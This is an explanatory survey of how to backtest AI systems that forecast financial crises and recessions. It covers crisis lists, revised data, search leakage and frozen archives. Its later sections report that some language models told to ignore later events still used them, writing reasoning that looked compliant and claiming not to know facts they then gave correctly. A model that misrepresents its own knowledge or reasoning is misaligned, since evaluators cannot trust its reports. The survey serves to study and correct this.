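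In an earlier draft, *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises* (2019), Baron, Verner and Xiong tested the older lists for hindsight. If compilers had used only what people knew when a crisis began, share prices would already have reflected that knowledge, and bank shares should have earned at least a normal return from then on. Instead, bank shares lost more than 15% over the next four years, while other shares gained about 15%. By contrast, after a 30% fall, which anyone could observe at the time, bank shares rose on average. The lists therefore seem to favour episodes that later got worse over those that governments averted or that passed quickly. Investors' slowness to recognise losses could also explain some of this, but then bank shares should have kept falling after the 30% drops too.

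Romer and Romer worry that lists date crises too early, whereas Baron and colleagues conclude that the older lists date them too late, because bank shares had already fallen by 30% about three months before the listed starting dates. Late dates make an AI system look better at prediction than it is. If the tester dates the US crisis from the panic of September 2008, a warning in March 2008 looks like foresight, although bank shares had already fallen by 30% by February.

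The list based on share prices also relies on hindsight. When bank shares fall by 30%, nobody yet knows whether widespread failures will follow and put the episode on the list. Baron and colleagues designed the list to study past crises, and accept that it may favour severe ones. A test of forecasting also needs the 30% falls that did not lead to a crisis, which the list leaves out.

Currency crises are easier to list. Laeven and Valencia's 2020 edition counts a currency crisis when a currency loses at least 30% against the dollar within a year, and at least ten percentage points more than in the year before. This rule gives 236 crises between 1970 and 2017. The thresholds are still a choice, but anyone could have applied the rule at the time.

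### Dates on which nothing happened

Suppose a tester picks ten famous crises and asks an AI system, as of a year before each, for the probability of a crisis within twelve months. A system that always answers 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is almost perfect, while one that always answers 10% gets 0.81. If the tester adds 90 dates that no crisis followed, the base rate becomes 10%. The system that always answers 90% then scores 0.73, and the one that always answers 10% scores 0.09.

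Calm years are easy to get right, so the test also needs dates when a crisis seemed likely but did not come. In mid-2022, for example, American consumer sentiment fell to historic lows while employment stayed strong and output kept growing, and commentators coined the word "vibecession". To see how reliable such sentiment is, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues backtested recession models from August 1999 to May 2026. They compared a model using conventional data, such as employment, output and interest rates, with one using "soft" data, mostly consumer surveys and the tone of news and business reports. The soft-data model caught more of the months that preceded recessions but gave more false alarms. A language model that reads the news may well have the same tendency, which a test without scares would not reveal.

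Some scares pass because governments act. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew 42 billion dollars in one day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Laeven and Valencia judge that early intervention stopped the run from spreading, so the episode is not on their list. A backtest against that list would count an AI system's warning of a US banking crisis that year as a false alarm, although the system would have been right that the banks were weak.

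Romer and Romer's scale partly solves this problem because it also records milder trouble. It rates France in early 1996, after the rescue of the bank Crédit Lyonnais, as a minor crisis and Germany in late 1974 as a credit disruption. Neither episode is on Laeven and Valencia's list. Both make good test dates because the OECD described the strain at the time, so the tester can find them without relying on memory. The published version, *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (Romer and Romer 2017), extends the scale to 2012.

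### Questions that give away the answer

A language model can sometimes infer the answer to a test question from the fact that the question is being asked. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 who keeps only questions with known answers can include it, because she died in 2022. But a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

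They found the same flaw in published tests of AI forecasters. One set contained questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have settled that question so early. For this reason, at least 3.8% of the set could be answered without forecasting, as could at least 10% of another set. Crisis questions with distant deadlines are especially prone to this flaw. If a tester in 2026 keeps only settled questions, the answer to any question about whether a country will have a banking crisis before 2035 must be yes.

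Other researchers write their questions after the events, from news reports. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the answer tends to be yes, and the details in the questions reveal this. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this estimate subjective.

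To measure how much the wording of such questions gives away the answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 to answer them from the wording alone, and it got about 80% right. The main text of the paper describes these as yes-or-no questions, but the appendix describes them as questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the model got only 55% and 59%, against 50% for guessing. Some researchers add altered versions of each question with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because the questions remain oddly specific.

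The date in a backtest question can give away the answer. Suppose a tester asks, as of 2007, whether a large US investment bank will file for bankruptcy in September 2008. Nobody in 2007 had a reason to single out that month. The choice of countries can also give answers away, for example if the tester asks about Iceland in 2007 but never about New Zealand.

### Fixing the test in advance

A tester can avoid most of these problems by settling five things, and publishing them, before running the AI system for the first time.

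1. **Events.** Take the crises from a numerical rule or from a named edition of a published list, and decide what to do with borderline cases. Score the forecasts against a second list as well. If the system beats the experts on only one of them, the result is weak.
2. **Horizon.** Use the same window for every forecast date. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues ask each month whether the United States will be in recession in any of the next h months, so with h = 6 a January forecast covers February to July. Because this makes forecasts easy once a recession is under way, report those made before it began separately.
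3. **Last forecast date.** Stop early enough to be able to verify a no as well as a yes. For US recessions this means leaving a year or so after the window closes, because the NBER can take that long to announce that one has begun. Banking crises need longer, because Laeven and Valencia added some from 2014 only in 2026.
4. **Non-events.** Include every month or quarter of the period, for every country covered. If that costs too much, keep all the crises, draw the other dates at random, and weight the scores so that crises count only as often as they really occur. Choose any extra scares by a rule that people could have applied at the time, such as a 30% fall in bank shares.
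5. **Wording.** Use one template in which only the country and the date change. Spell out the definition of a crisis in the question, because a reference to Laeven and Valencia's list would make no sense in 2006, two years before they first published it.

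## Rebuilding what could be known on the forecast date

The tester also has to decide what the AI system may read before it answers. An economist in September 2008 had the official statistics, newspapers and web pages available that month. Agencies have since revised the statistics, and many of the web pages have changed or disappeared.

### Economic figures

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of output within weeks, using incomplete data, and revise it for years. A data vintage is the series as it stood on a given date. The table gives three vintages of US output growth in 2008. The figures are annual rates, which show how much output would change in a year at each quarter's pace.

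| Quarter of 2008 | As of 26 September 2008 | As of 30 January 2009 | As of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9% | 0.9% | −1.7% |
| Second | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Third | not yet published | −0.5% | −2.1% |
| Fourth | not yet published | −3.8% | −8.5% |

The September figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product and Corporate Profits, Second Quarter 2008 (final)* (2008), and the January figures from the bureau's *Table 1.1.1. Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2009). The last column comes from *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database.

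On 26 September 2008, eleven days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, official figures showed that US GDP had grown in both of the first two quarters of the year. Today's figures show a fall in the first quarter. If the tester takes today's series and cuts it off at June 2008, the AI system sees a decline that was missing from the figures forecasters had at the time.

The estimate for the fourth quarter changed even more. It was first −3.8%, and four weeks later the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009) lowered it to −6.2%, so a system with a forecast date in mid-February 2009 should see −3.8%. Goolsbee (2011), in *Advance Estimate of GDP for the Second Quarter of 2011*, reported a further cut from −6.8% to −8.9%. Revisions can also make a recession look milder. The January 2009 table showed output falling slightly in the last quarter of 2007,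 but today's figures show growth of 2.5%.

Revisions can also change the outcome the tester scores against. In February 2009 the bureau reported that output had grown by 1.1% in 2008 as a whole. In July 2011 its *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2011 (advance estimate)* (2011) showed a fall of 0.3%. The current official table, which DBnomics' *Gross domestic product* reproduces, shows growth of 0.1%. Under the rule An and colleagues used, 2008 counts as a US recession on the 2011 figures but not on the current ones.

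The same problem affects probabilities. The SPF panel's 47% chance of a fall in output in the first quarter of 2008 gets a Brier score of 0.22 against the September 2008 figure and 0.28 against today's (lower is better). An AI system that had said 90% would go from 0.81 to 0.01. Scoring against today's figures also favours a language model that learned the revised history in training. The tester should therefore choose the vintage for scoring in advance, and preferably also report scores against an early vintage, which is arguably what the panel was trying to predict.

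Several archives keep old vintages. Whenever a series in FRED changes, a sister database called ALFRED stores the previous version, according to the FRED Blog (2024). Fernandez, Koenig and Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy (2012), in *Real-Time Historical Dataset Enhances Accuracy of Economic Analyses*, describe three others:

- The Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists, by Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, has snapshots of US data from 1965.
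- The OECD's revisions database covers its member countries from January 1999.
- The Dallas Fed's own set covers 13 variables for 26 OECD countries from 1962 to 1998. Its researchers compiled it partly from paper copies.

Fernandez and colleagues also found that the choice of data vintage can create a false appearance of forecasting skill. An economist could predict the pound's exchange rate over short periods with revised data, but not with the data available at the time.

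These archives leave out most poorer countries. Azerbaijan, Angola and Ghana all have crises on Laeven and Valencia's list but do not belong to the OECD. For such countries the tester may have to copy figures out of old reports by hand. Interest rates and share prices are easier because nobody revises them, but companies can revise their accounts. Paleka and colleagues cite Enron, which restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures.

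### Why documents collected today carry hindsight

Web pages rarely have official dated versions. The University of North Texas's web archive saved the Bureau of Economic Analysis's release page twice in the autumn of 2008. The September copy, *Gross Domestic Product and Corporate Profits* (2008), reports GDP growth of 3.3% in the second quarter. The November copy from the same address, *Gross Domestic Product* (2008), reports a fall of 0.3% in the third. Anyone who followed a September link to that page in November would have seen figures released in October.

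Many researchers who backtest language models have relied on search engines to exclude pages published after the forecast date. Google and DuckDuckGo both let users limit results to pages from before a chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested both filters on about 390 Metaculus questions. They set the filter to the day each question opened, collected roughly 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade each page for leakage from 0 to 4. A 3 meant the page allowed a strong inference about the answer, and a 4 meant it revealed the answer.

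| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 3 or 4 | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 4 | 41% | 55% |

El Lahib and colleagues measured how much leaked answers helped a forecaster. They took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer. With only clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as with no pages (0.244) and barely better than answering 50% every time. When it saw only the pages graded 3 or 4, its score was 0.108 (0.10 in the paper's abstract), so almost all of the improvement came from leakage. A normal backtest would show a smaller effect, because some of its questions would have no page that revealed the answer and the leaking pages would be mixed with clean ones. The same model graded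 the pages and made the forecasts, so any misreadings may have affected both. Its grades matched those of human graders 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as one grade.

Information from after the forecast date leaked in several ways. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 that its owners had updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that contained no later information itself but appeared next to a list of related stories, one of them about a launch in December 2023. The date on a page is not a reliable check either, since one page with a last-updated date of 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

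A page can leak an outcome through what it omits. One forecasting question from 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, and a CNN timeline of their relations up to 2025 mentioned no war. A history of British banks written today would similarly reveal which ones survived 2008.

Leakage was higher for older forecast dates. For questions opened in 2021 and 2022, over 46% of the pages from either engine contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025. Leakage may well be worse for a forecast date in 2007, since the surviving pages have had much longer to change.

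Paleka and colleagues point out that dropping every page that mentions later events also loses evidence. Such a page may have pointed towards the wrong outcome before someone updated it. Dropping it removes evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time, which makes the system look better than it is.

Date filters also leave today's search ranking in place, which is the likely cause of the "wuhan" results that Paleka and colleagues found. When they searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, which is a sensible result only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Similarly, a search for "bank risk" with a forecast date in 2007 could bring up the banks that later failed.

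Even a collection of genuine documents from 2007 can contain hindsight if someone selected them after the crisis. After Lehman Brothers collapsed, investigators and historians published many of its internal papers, while few people went through the files of banks that survived. An AI system that finds fifty documents on Lehman and two on a similar bank can guess which one failed without reading any. Complete runs, such as every issue of a newspaper up to the forecast date, are safer than documents chosen for their relevance to the crisis.

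### Snapshots saved at the time

The most reliable way to keep later information out is to save the documents before the event. While a question is still open, FutureSearch sends research agents onto the web and stores the 10,000 to 20,000 pages they typically find. In the backtest, the forecasting system searches only these stored pages. The third edition of the test has 2,386 questions, according to FutureSearch's (2026) leaderboard.

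FutureSearch's tool still ranks pages with a live Google search, then drops any that are not in the store. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, note that later events can push pages up this ranking, a possible leak that the tool's developers acknowledge. Their own archive uses a search method based on word counts, with all statistics taken from documents that existed on the forecast date. It holds about 20 million captures of news pages, along with the last version of each relevant Wikipedia article before that date. *FutureSim* (2026) also uses a fixed news archive, after its developers found faults in the date filtering of commercial search services.

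A frozen archive can also contain too little. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) filters the live web instead, on the grounds that a snapshot covers only a small part of what people could have found at the time. But its filter has access to the answer to each question. Wang and colleagues report that it withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result. In a backtest of 2008, a similar filter could remove the few articles that predicted the crash.

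Wang and colleagues add live web pages to their archive too, but the language model that screens them is given neither the question nor the answer. It judges only whether the text was public by the forecast date, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When they repeated the screening of 3,087 pages more carefully, they found that 14 (about 0.5%) had passed but contained later information. Each run of one model on one question involved roughly 130 screened pages, so at that rate about every second run would include a leaking page, though many of these pages may have no bearing on the question.

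None of these collections could be used to backtest forecasts of the 2008 crisis. FutureSearch can save pages only for questions it is asking now, *FutureSim*'s archive starts in January 2023, and the news archive that Wang and colleagues use starts in 2016. The last could cover the 2020 recession. The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 would be a useful false alarm to test, and every archive with news from that month covers it.

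### Hindcast

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) built a frozen archive of about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums on the discussion site Reddit, dated from January 2024 to January 2026. Reddit suits this purpose because a separate project has saved it every month, and the saved copies don't change when users edit or delete their posts. Each document has an exact creation time. The database checks this against the forecast date every time the AI system searches or opens a post, so researchers don't have to trust the system to avoid later material.

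The questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Ye and colleagues can compare each forecast with the outcome and with the traders' estimate on the same date. They tested nine fairly small language models, all released before the test period, on 216 markets. Each model answered from memory alone and again after searching the archive, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

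Searching improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. The best result came from Qwen3-32B, which went from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model's score worsened from 0.256 to 0.318, and Ye and colleagues suspect its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

The archive's effect varied widely by topic. It helped with sports, awards and commodity prices, where Reddit users discuss checkable facts. It did the most harm in entertainment, where nearly all the questions were about whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually predicted that they wouldn't. Models with the archive treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would reach the top. An AI system that reads investors' forums before a financial scare could make the same mistake and raise a false alarm.

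These results probably overstate how useful the archive is. Ye and colleagues automatically searched for posts supporting the outcome that later occurred, and kept only markets with strong support. They did this so that the archive would contain useful evidence, but it let hindsight shape the test. The same rule applied to recessions would keep those that people had discussed beforehand and drop those that surprised everyone, which are the ones a forecaster would most need help with. Ye and colleagues also balanced the outcomes, with 106 yes and 110 no, although 83% of the resolved markets they started from had ended in no.

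The forecasts are also short-range. The median gap between the forecast date and the close of the market was 23 days, whereas economists start to have trouble predicting recessions several quarters ahead. Extending the design to older crises would add another problem, because the archive ranks posts with a language model from 2025. That does little harm when most forecast dates fall in January 2026, but ranking documents from 2007 this way could introduce eighteen years of hindsight. A frozen archive also doesn't remove what the forecasting model learned in training, which is why Ye and colleagues used only models older than their test period.

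### Crises before the web archives

The tester can reconstruct some of the web as it was in 2007–09. Wikipedia, which began in 2001, keeps a timestamped copy of every revision of an article, so the June 2007 version of a bank's page is easy to recover. The Internet Archive has saved web pages since 1996, but the tester has to search its Wayback Machine mainly by address, which means knowing which pages to look up and perhaps choosing them with hindsight.

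For earlier crises the main sources are scanned publications. The St. Louis Fed's FRASER, which *Economic Data as Snapshots in Time* (Stierholz, 2005) describes as "an image archive of economic statistical publications", holds mostly documents from government or bodies close to it. The OECD's *Economic Outlook*, central banks' annual reports and old newspapers, all of which Romer and Romer used, can supply the narrative. Unlike web pages, scans are not updated. The tester should still go by a document's release date, because a report on the second quarter may not have appeared until August.

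Scans are harder for a machine to read. FRASER warns that its automatically extracted text may contain errors. In its copy of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real GDP Declines 3.8 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009), a stray "ug" follows the headline and the chart has become a column of loose numbers. A misread minus sign or decimal point could change a forecast, so the tester should take the figures from a vintage database and use the scans only for the words.

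The scans also leave out much of what forecasters knew. A bank economist in 1973 read private research and spoke to clients and colleagues, and little of that survives in any public archive. An AI system limited to official reports and newspapers would therefore have less information than the panel it competes with, and if its forecasts are worse, the missing sources may be the reason.

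## What language models remember, and whether they can set it aside

Even if every document an AI system reads dates from June 2007, the model still has whatever it learned in training. To deal with this, testers commonly either instruct the model to ignore everything after the forecast date or hide the names and dates in the documents so that it cannot tell which events they concern. Neither method has worked reliably, and testers can't tell from the forecasts alone when one has worked.

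### Why skill and memory look the same

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, set out the difficulty formally. The tester wants to know what a model would have forecast if its developer had trained it only on text up to the forecast date t. Nobody has that model, so the tester asks the full one and adds an instruction to use nothing later:

$$\text{wanted: } f_{\theta_t}(Q) \qquad\qquad \text{observed: } f_{\theta}(Q, P)$$

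Here Q is the question, P is the instruction, θ is the full model's weights, and θₜ is the weights that the same training would have produced from text dated t or earlier.

Suppose a model is told to use only information available in June 2007, and it gives a 90% chance that a US recession will start within a year. It may have reasoned well from falling house prices, or it may have ignored the instruction and recalled that a recession began that December. A forecast of 10% is just as ambiguous, because the model may have missed the recession or may be imitating economists' forecasts from 2007, which were also in its training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the model's answer is compatible with every possible value of the forecast it would have made from the information available at the time. Economists call such a quantity "not identified".

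The same holds if a developer trains the model to forget later events, because the tester cannot tell from its answers whether it has forgotten them or learned not to reveal them. A failed attempt to draw out a memory does not show that the memory is absent, because a different question might succeed.

The problem also affects tasks that look like reading rather than forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing, which today's model might classify as negative even though a model trained only on earlier text might classify it as optimistic. If a tester asks for the risks mentioned in a company's 2007 earnings call, the model may select the ones that later materialised. So an AI system that summarises old documents before making a forecast could leak the outcome through the summary.

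The proof concerns what a tester can learn from the answers alone. A tester can still estimate how much a model leaks on average by comparing its forecasts of events before and after its training cutoff, as several of the experiments on instructions do.

### What models recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, only the name of an economic series and a date, and asked it for the figure. The table shows the model's average error, ignoring sign.

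| Figure | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Ten-year interest rate | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| Output growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index | 0.6% | 16.9% |

The later period has only 17 months of data and six quarters of output growth. Unemployment also changes slowly, so a guess near the last known figure is never far off. The contrast in share prices is harder to explain without memory.

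They also showed GPT-4o the *Wall Street Journal*'s front-page headlines for a single day, without the date. It named the right month and year for 90% of the days before its cutoff and the exact day for 47%. For later days it got the month and year right 21% of the time. Deleting the dates from September 2008 newspapers would therefore do little to hide when they appeared.

In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that recall was more uneven in another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. It recalled unemployment and inflation well back to the Second World War, though it overstated inflation in some periods before 1990. Its recall of output was much worse. In the 2010s its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.07 points for unemployment, 0.15 for inflation and 1.07 for output growth. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model or the prompt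 may explain why Lopez-Lira and colleagues found better recall. The difference may also come from Crane and colleagues' use of quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is volatile.

Claude missed most of the quarter-to-quarter swings in output but followed the business cycle well. It needs only the cycle to answer a question about a recession, so its poor recall of output is less reassuring for crisis questions than it might seem.

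Crane and colleagues then looked at how the errors arise and found that, when asked for output growth as first published, Claude blended the first figure with the revised one. The best-fitting mixture for its 1980 to 2019 answers put about 66% of the weight on the first figure and 34% on the revised one. With those weights, the September 2008 figure for growth in the first quarter of that year (0.9%) and today's figure (−1.7%) average to about zero. Even when a tester supplies old data vintages, the model may still partly remember the revisions.

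They also tested whether later quarters influence the model's memory of earlier ones. They asked for growth in quarter t as first published and told Claude not to use any later data. They then compared its error with the next quarter's surprise, meaning the gap between actual growth and what the SPF panel had forecast:

$$\text{error}_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t \qquad\qquad \text{surprise}_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - \text{SPF forecast of } y_{t+1} \text{ made in } t$$

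Here y is published growth and ŷ is the model's answer. If the model uses no information from after the forecast date, its error should be unrelated to any surprise that came later.

A simple comparison showed no connection, but one appeared when Crane and colleagues controlled for current and past growth and for the panel's forecast. For each point by which the next quarter's growth beat the forecast, Claude's figure for the current quarter was about 0.27 points higher in 1960–89 and 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024, leaving out 2020. With 2020 included, there was no significant connection over the whole period. They call the evidence preliminary.

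The test also assumes that the panel made good use of the information it had. If it did not, a very good forecaster might have foreseen some of the "surprise". Crane and colleagues think it possible but implausible that a model with such foresight would make recall errors this predictable. If the effect is real, the model would rate the quarter before a sudden collapse as weaker than anyone did at the time.

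The model also made mistakes about when figures had been published. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked Claude which month's figures were the latest available for 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator cited figures that had not yet come out. Those figures usually came out within days. In January 2015, for example, its answers assumed the employment report had come out on the usual first Friday, but it came out a week later. When they told Claude to be less cautious, it cited fewer out-of-date figures and more unpublished ones. A tester can avoid this particular problem by listing in the prompt the figures published by the forecast date.

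### High accuracy alone does not prove leakage

Crane and colleagues also asked Claude to forecast one quarter ahead, from 1995 to 2019, using only what was known in the middle of each quarter. Its errors were about the same size as the SPF panel's, and often somewhat smaller. They were only modestly larger than when Claude could use everything it knew, so it may have drawn on later knowledge despite the instruction.

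They do not treat this accuracy as strong evidence of leakage, because a language model may be good enough at forecasting to beat the panel without it, so they studied errors of recall instead. They suspect that later information improves the forecasts while a hazy memory of both the past data and the outcome worsens them, and that these effects partly cancel out. An AI system that does only slightly better than the experts in a backtest may therefore still be benefiting from leakage.

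### Hiding names and dates

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested masking on the opening statements of company earnings calls from 2006 to 2023. They replaced company names, numbers, places and dates with labels such as "number_a" and asked GPT-4o to identify the company and the quarter. The model named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies generally and in 31% of calls by small ones. It correctly identified the retailer Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one masked text about furniture orders, shipping delays and a change in tax law.

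Dates were usually harder to identify. The model found the right quarter and year in 93% of Apple's calls, but in fewer than 10% of calls in each size group. Models also identified less from shorter texts. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the company 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random guess.

Masking a country before a crisis would probably be harder than masking a company, though no study here tested this. A text about an unnamed economy with falling house prices, failing mortgage lenders and a central bank cutting rates points to the United States in 2007 or 2008, and the approximate date is enough for a model to recall that a crisis followed.

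A tester could remove more detail, but *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that names and numbers also help a reader interpret the text. The same announcement can be a bad sign at a retailer close to bankruptcy and show disciplined cost control at a profitable technology company. If a masked forecast is poor, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks skill or the masking removed information it needed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore accept masking only if later knowledge could not change the answer and the model still does better than chance.

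### Telling the model to forget

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for US output growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They lead with the version that put this restriction only in the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. In that version, GPT-4o was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5% for 98% of quarters after 2010, the same share as for earlier quarters.

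The model complied more when the user's message repeated the restriction. It declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and its average error on the rest was 0.59 points instead of 0.05. But by the paper's proof, a refusal cannot show that the model has lost access to the figures.

A newer study, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures a model's accuracy separately from its claims to know the answer. It uses 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, including economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The model chose each answer from a list of values and labeled it as known or predicted. The accuracy scores exclude numerical facts that could be answered correctly by repeating the previous month's value. On the remaining facts, guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

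With no date in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 39% of the outcomes as already known and answered 76% correctly. When the prompt told it to answer as of the end of the month before the outcome, it classified 1% as known, and its accuracy was 75%. For example, when the prompt set the date as 31 December 2020, GPT-5 answered that it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, but it gave the correct price, $55.51. With the date instruction, it answered correctly for 83% of facts from the period its training covered and 39% of later ones.

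Testers also can't remove remembered answers from a backtest by keeping only the questions for which a model responds that it doesn't know the answer. When Qian and colleagues applied this filter to facts from before GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, the model still answered 75% of the remaining questions correctly. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, because picking a remembered price from four options is easier than producing it, but a yes-or-no question about a recession also lets a model pick, from only two options.

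Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found a similar leak in models' probability forecasts. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments, of which 201 were settled before the earliest model cutoff and 276 after the latest. They told each model to use only information from before January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

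The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage in Brier score on the older questions. Those questions do not seem to have been easier, since human forecasters on Metaculus, in the first two weeks of each question, scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The models' difference is larger than the gaps Li and colleagues report elsewhere for models under the instruction, so it may come partly from runs without the instruction.

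Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. With the instruction, their remaining gap was 0.086, against 0.064 for the other six. Asking all the models to write out their reasoning widened the gaps slightly, to 0.097 and 0.067. Yet GPT-4o found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning, a slightly higher share than for the others. GPT-4o agreed with human checkers on 94% of a sample of 36.

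Li and colleagues think training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so the models learn to write an acceptable argument for an answer they already have. They did not test this explanation directly, and three models are too few to say much about reasoning models in general. Still, a tester can't rule out leakage just because the reasoning mentions nothing from after the forecast date.

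The most telling comparison uses questions that settled in the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, had to forecast the outcomes, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with a later cutoff, may have seen them. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. Memory is the likeliest reason for this 0.07 lead, which would otherwise look like a real advance in forecasting. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21.

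### Where instructions work better

Other researchers have had more success. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models by instructing them to act as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. On questions about facts, such as who was president, the models changed their answers to fit the earlier date about 82.5% of the time. On the meanings of words, such as "TikTok" before the app existed, they succeeded about 70% of the time.

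Language models succeeded in setting aside what they remember only about 19% of the time when a later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. One question asked, as of 2018, what year the Tokyo Olympics would be held. The right answer was 2020, but a model that remembers the pandemic tends to answer 2021. Recession forecasts are much more like this question than like one that asks who the president is. Reasoning models did better on these questions, with success rates of about 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3.

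Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the instruction by having the model first restate its cutoff date in a short sentence and then list relevant facts with their years. On the questions with an indirect link, under a stricter definition of success, this raised GPT-4o's rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to "think step by step" cut the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events.

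They also asked the model Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 named historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff up to nine years before the event. The success rate rose from 72% with the basic instruction to 89.5% with the improved one. But a model can pass this test by using the knowledge it should set aside. It can recall the date of the event, notice that it falls after the cutoff and answer no.

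These results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they seem to. Instructions can often change what a model says, but a backtest also needs the model's memory of later events not to affect its forecasts. If such a memory moves a probability from 15% to 40%, the new number contains no later fact that a reader could spot. The improved instruction is worth using because it takes almost no effort, but even on its best test it failed about one time in ten.

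### Why famous crises are probably the worst case

None of these studies measured leakage on a set of financial crises, so the argument that crises leak most is an inference from other evidence. Models recall widely covered subjects better. GPT-4o's average error on share prices from 1990 to 2023 was 11% for the largest fifth of companies and 25% for the smallest. In the Metaculus questions, the remaining gap was 0.111 for politics and geopolitics and only 0.010 for business. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes a model remember an outcome more strongly.

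The strongest link to crises comes from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, which measured how much probability Llama-3.3-70B put on a definite answer when given only a company's name and a date. For daily share prices, in data that begin in 2012, the average probability peaked at about 88% in 2020. For company investment, it peaked at 5% in 2020, with a second peak of 4.5% in 2008, so even in those years the model usually had no definite memory of an individual company's spending.

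Eliseev and Seleznev found direct evidence of a model using hindsight about 2008. When forecasting inflation as of 15 August 2008, Qwen3 justified its answer with the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

Crane and colleagues found larger errors for earlier decades, though this may partly be because the economy was more volatile then. A model might therefore know less about the 1973 recession than about the 2008 one. But a model that cannot recall output growth for any quarter of 1974 may still know that there was a recession, which is enough to answer a crisis question.

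If this inference is right, the best-known crises are the least useful for testing a language model, even though companies are most likely to advertise their results on them. A model might remember less about banking crises in smaller countries, which get less coverage in English, but a tester would have to measure that.

### Stated cutoffs and release dates

If a model cannot set its knowledge aside, the tester needs to know when that knowledge ends. Developers' stated cutoffs are a poor guide. Paleka and colleagues explain that developers give a cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The date may cover only the main body of training text. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which they collect later and which can add some newer information.

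They give a possible example in which GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That date became public only on 8 November, but they acknowledge that the model may have guessed, because October news reports had discussed a November visit.

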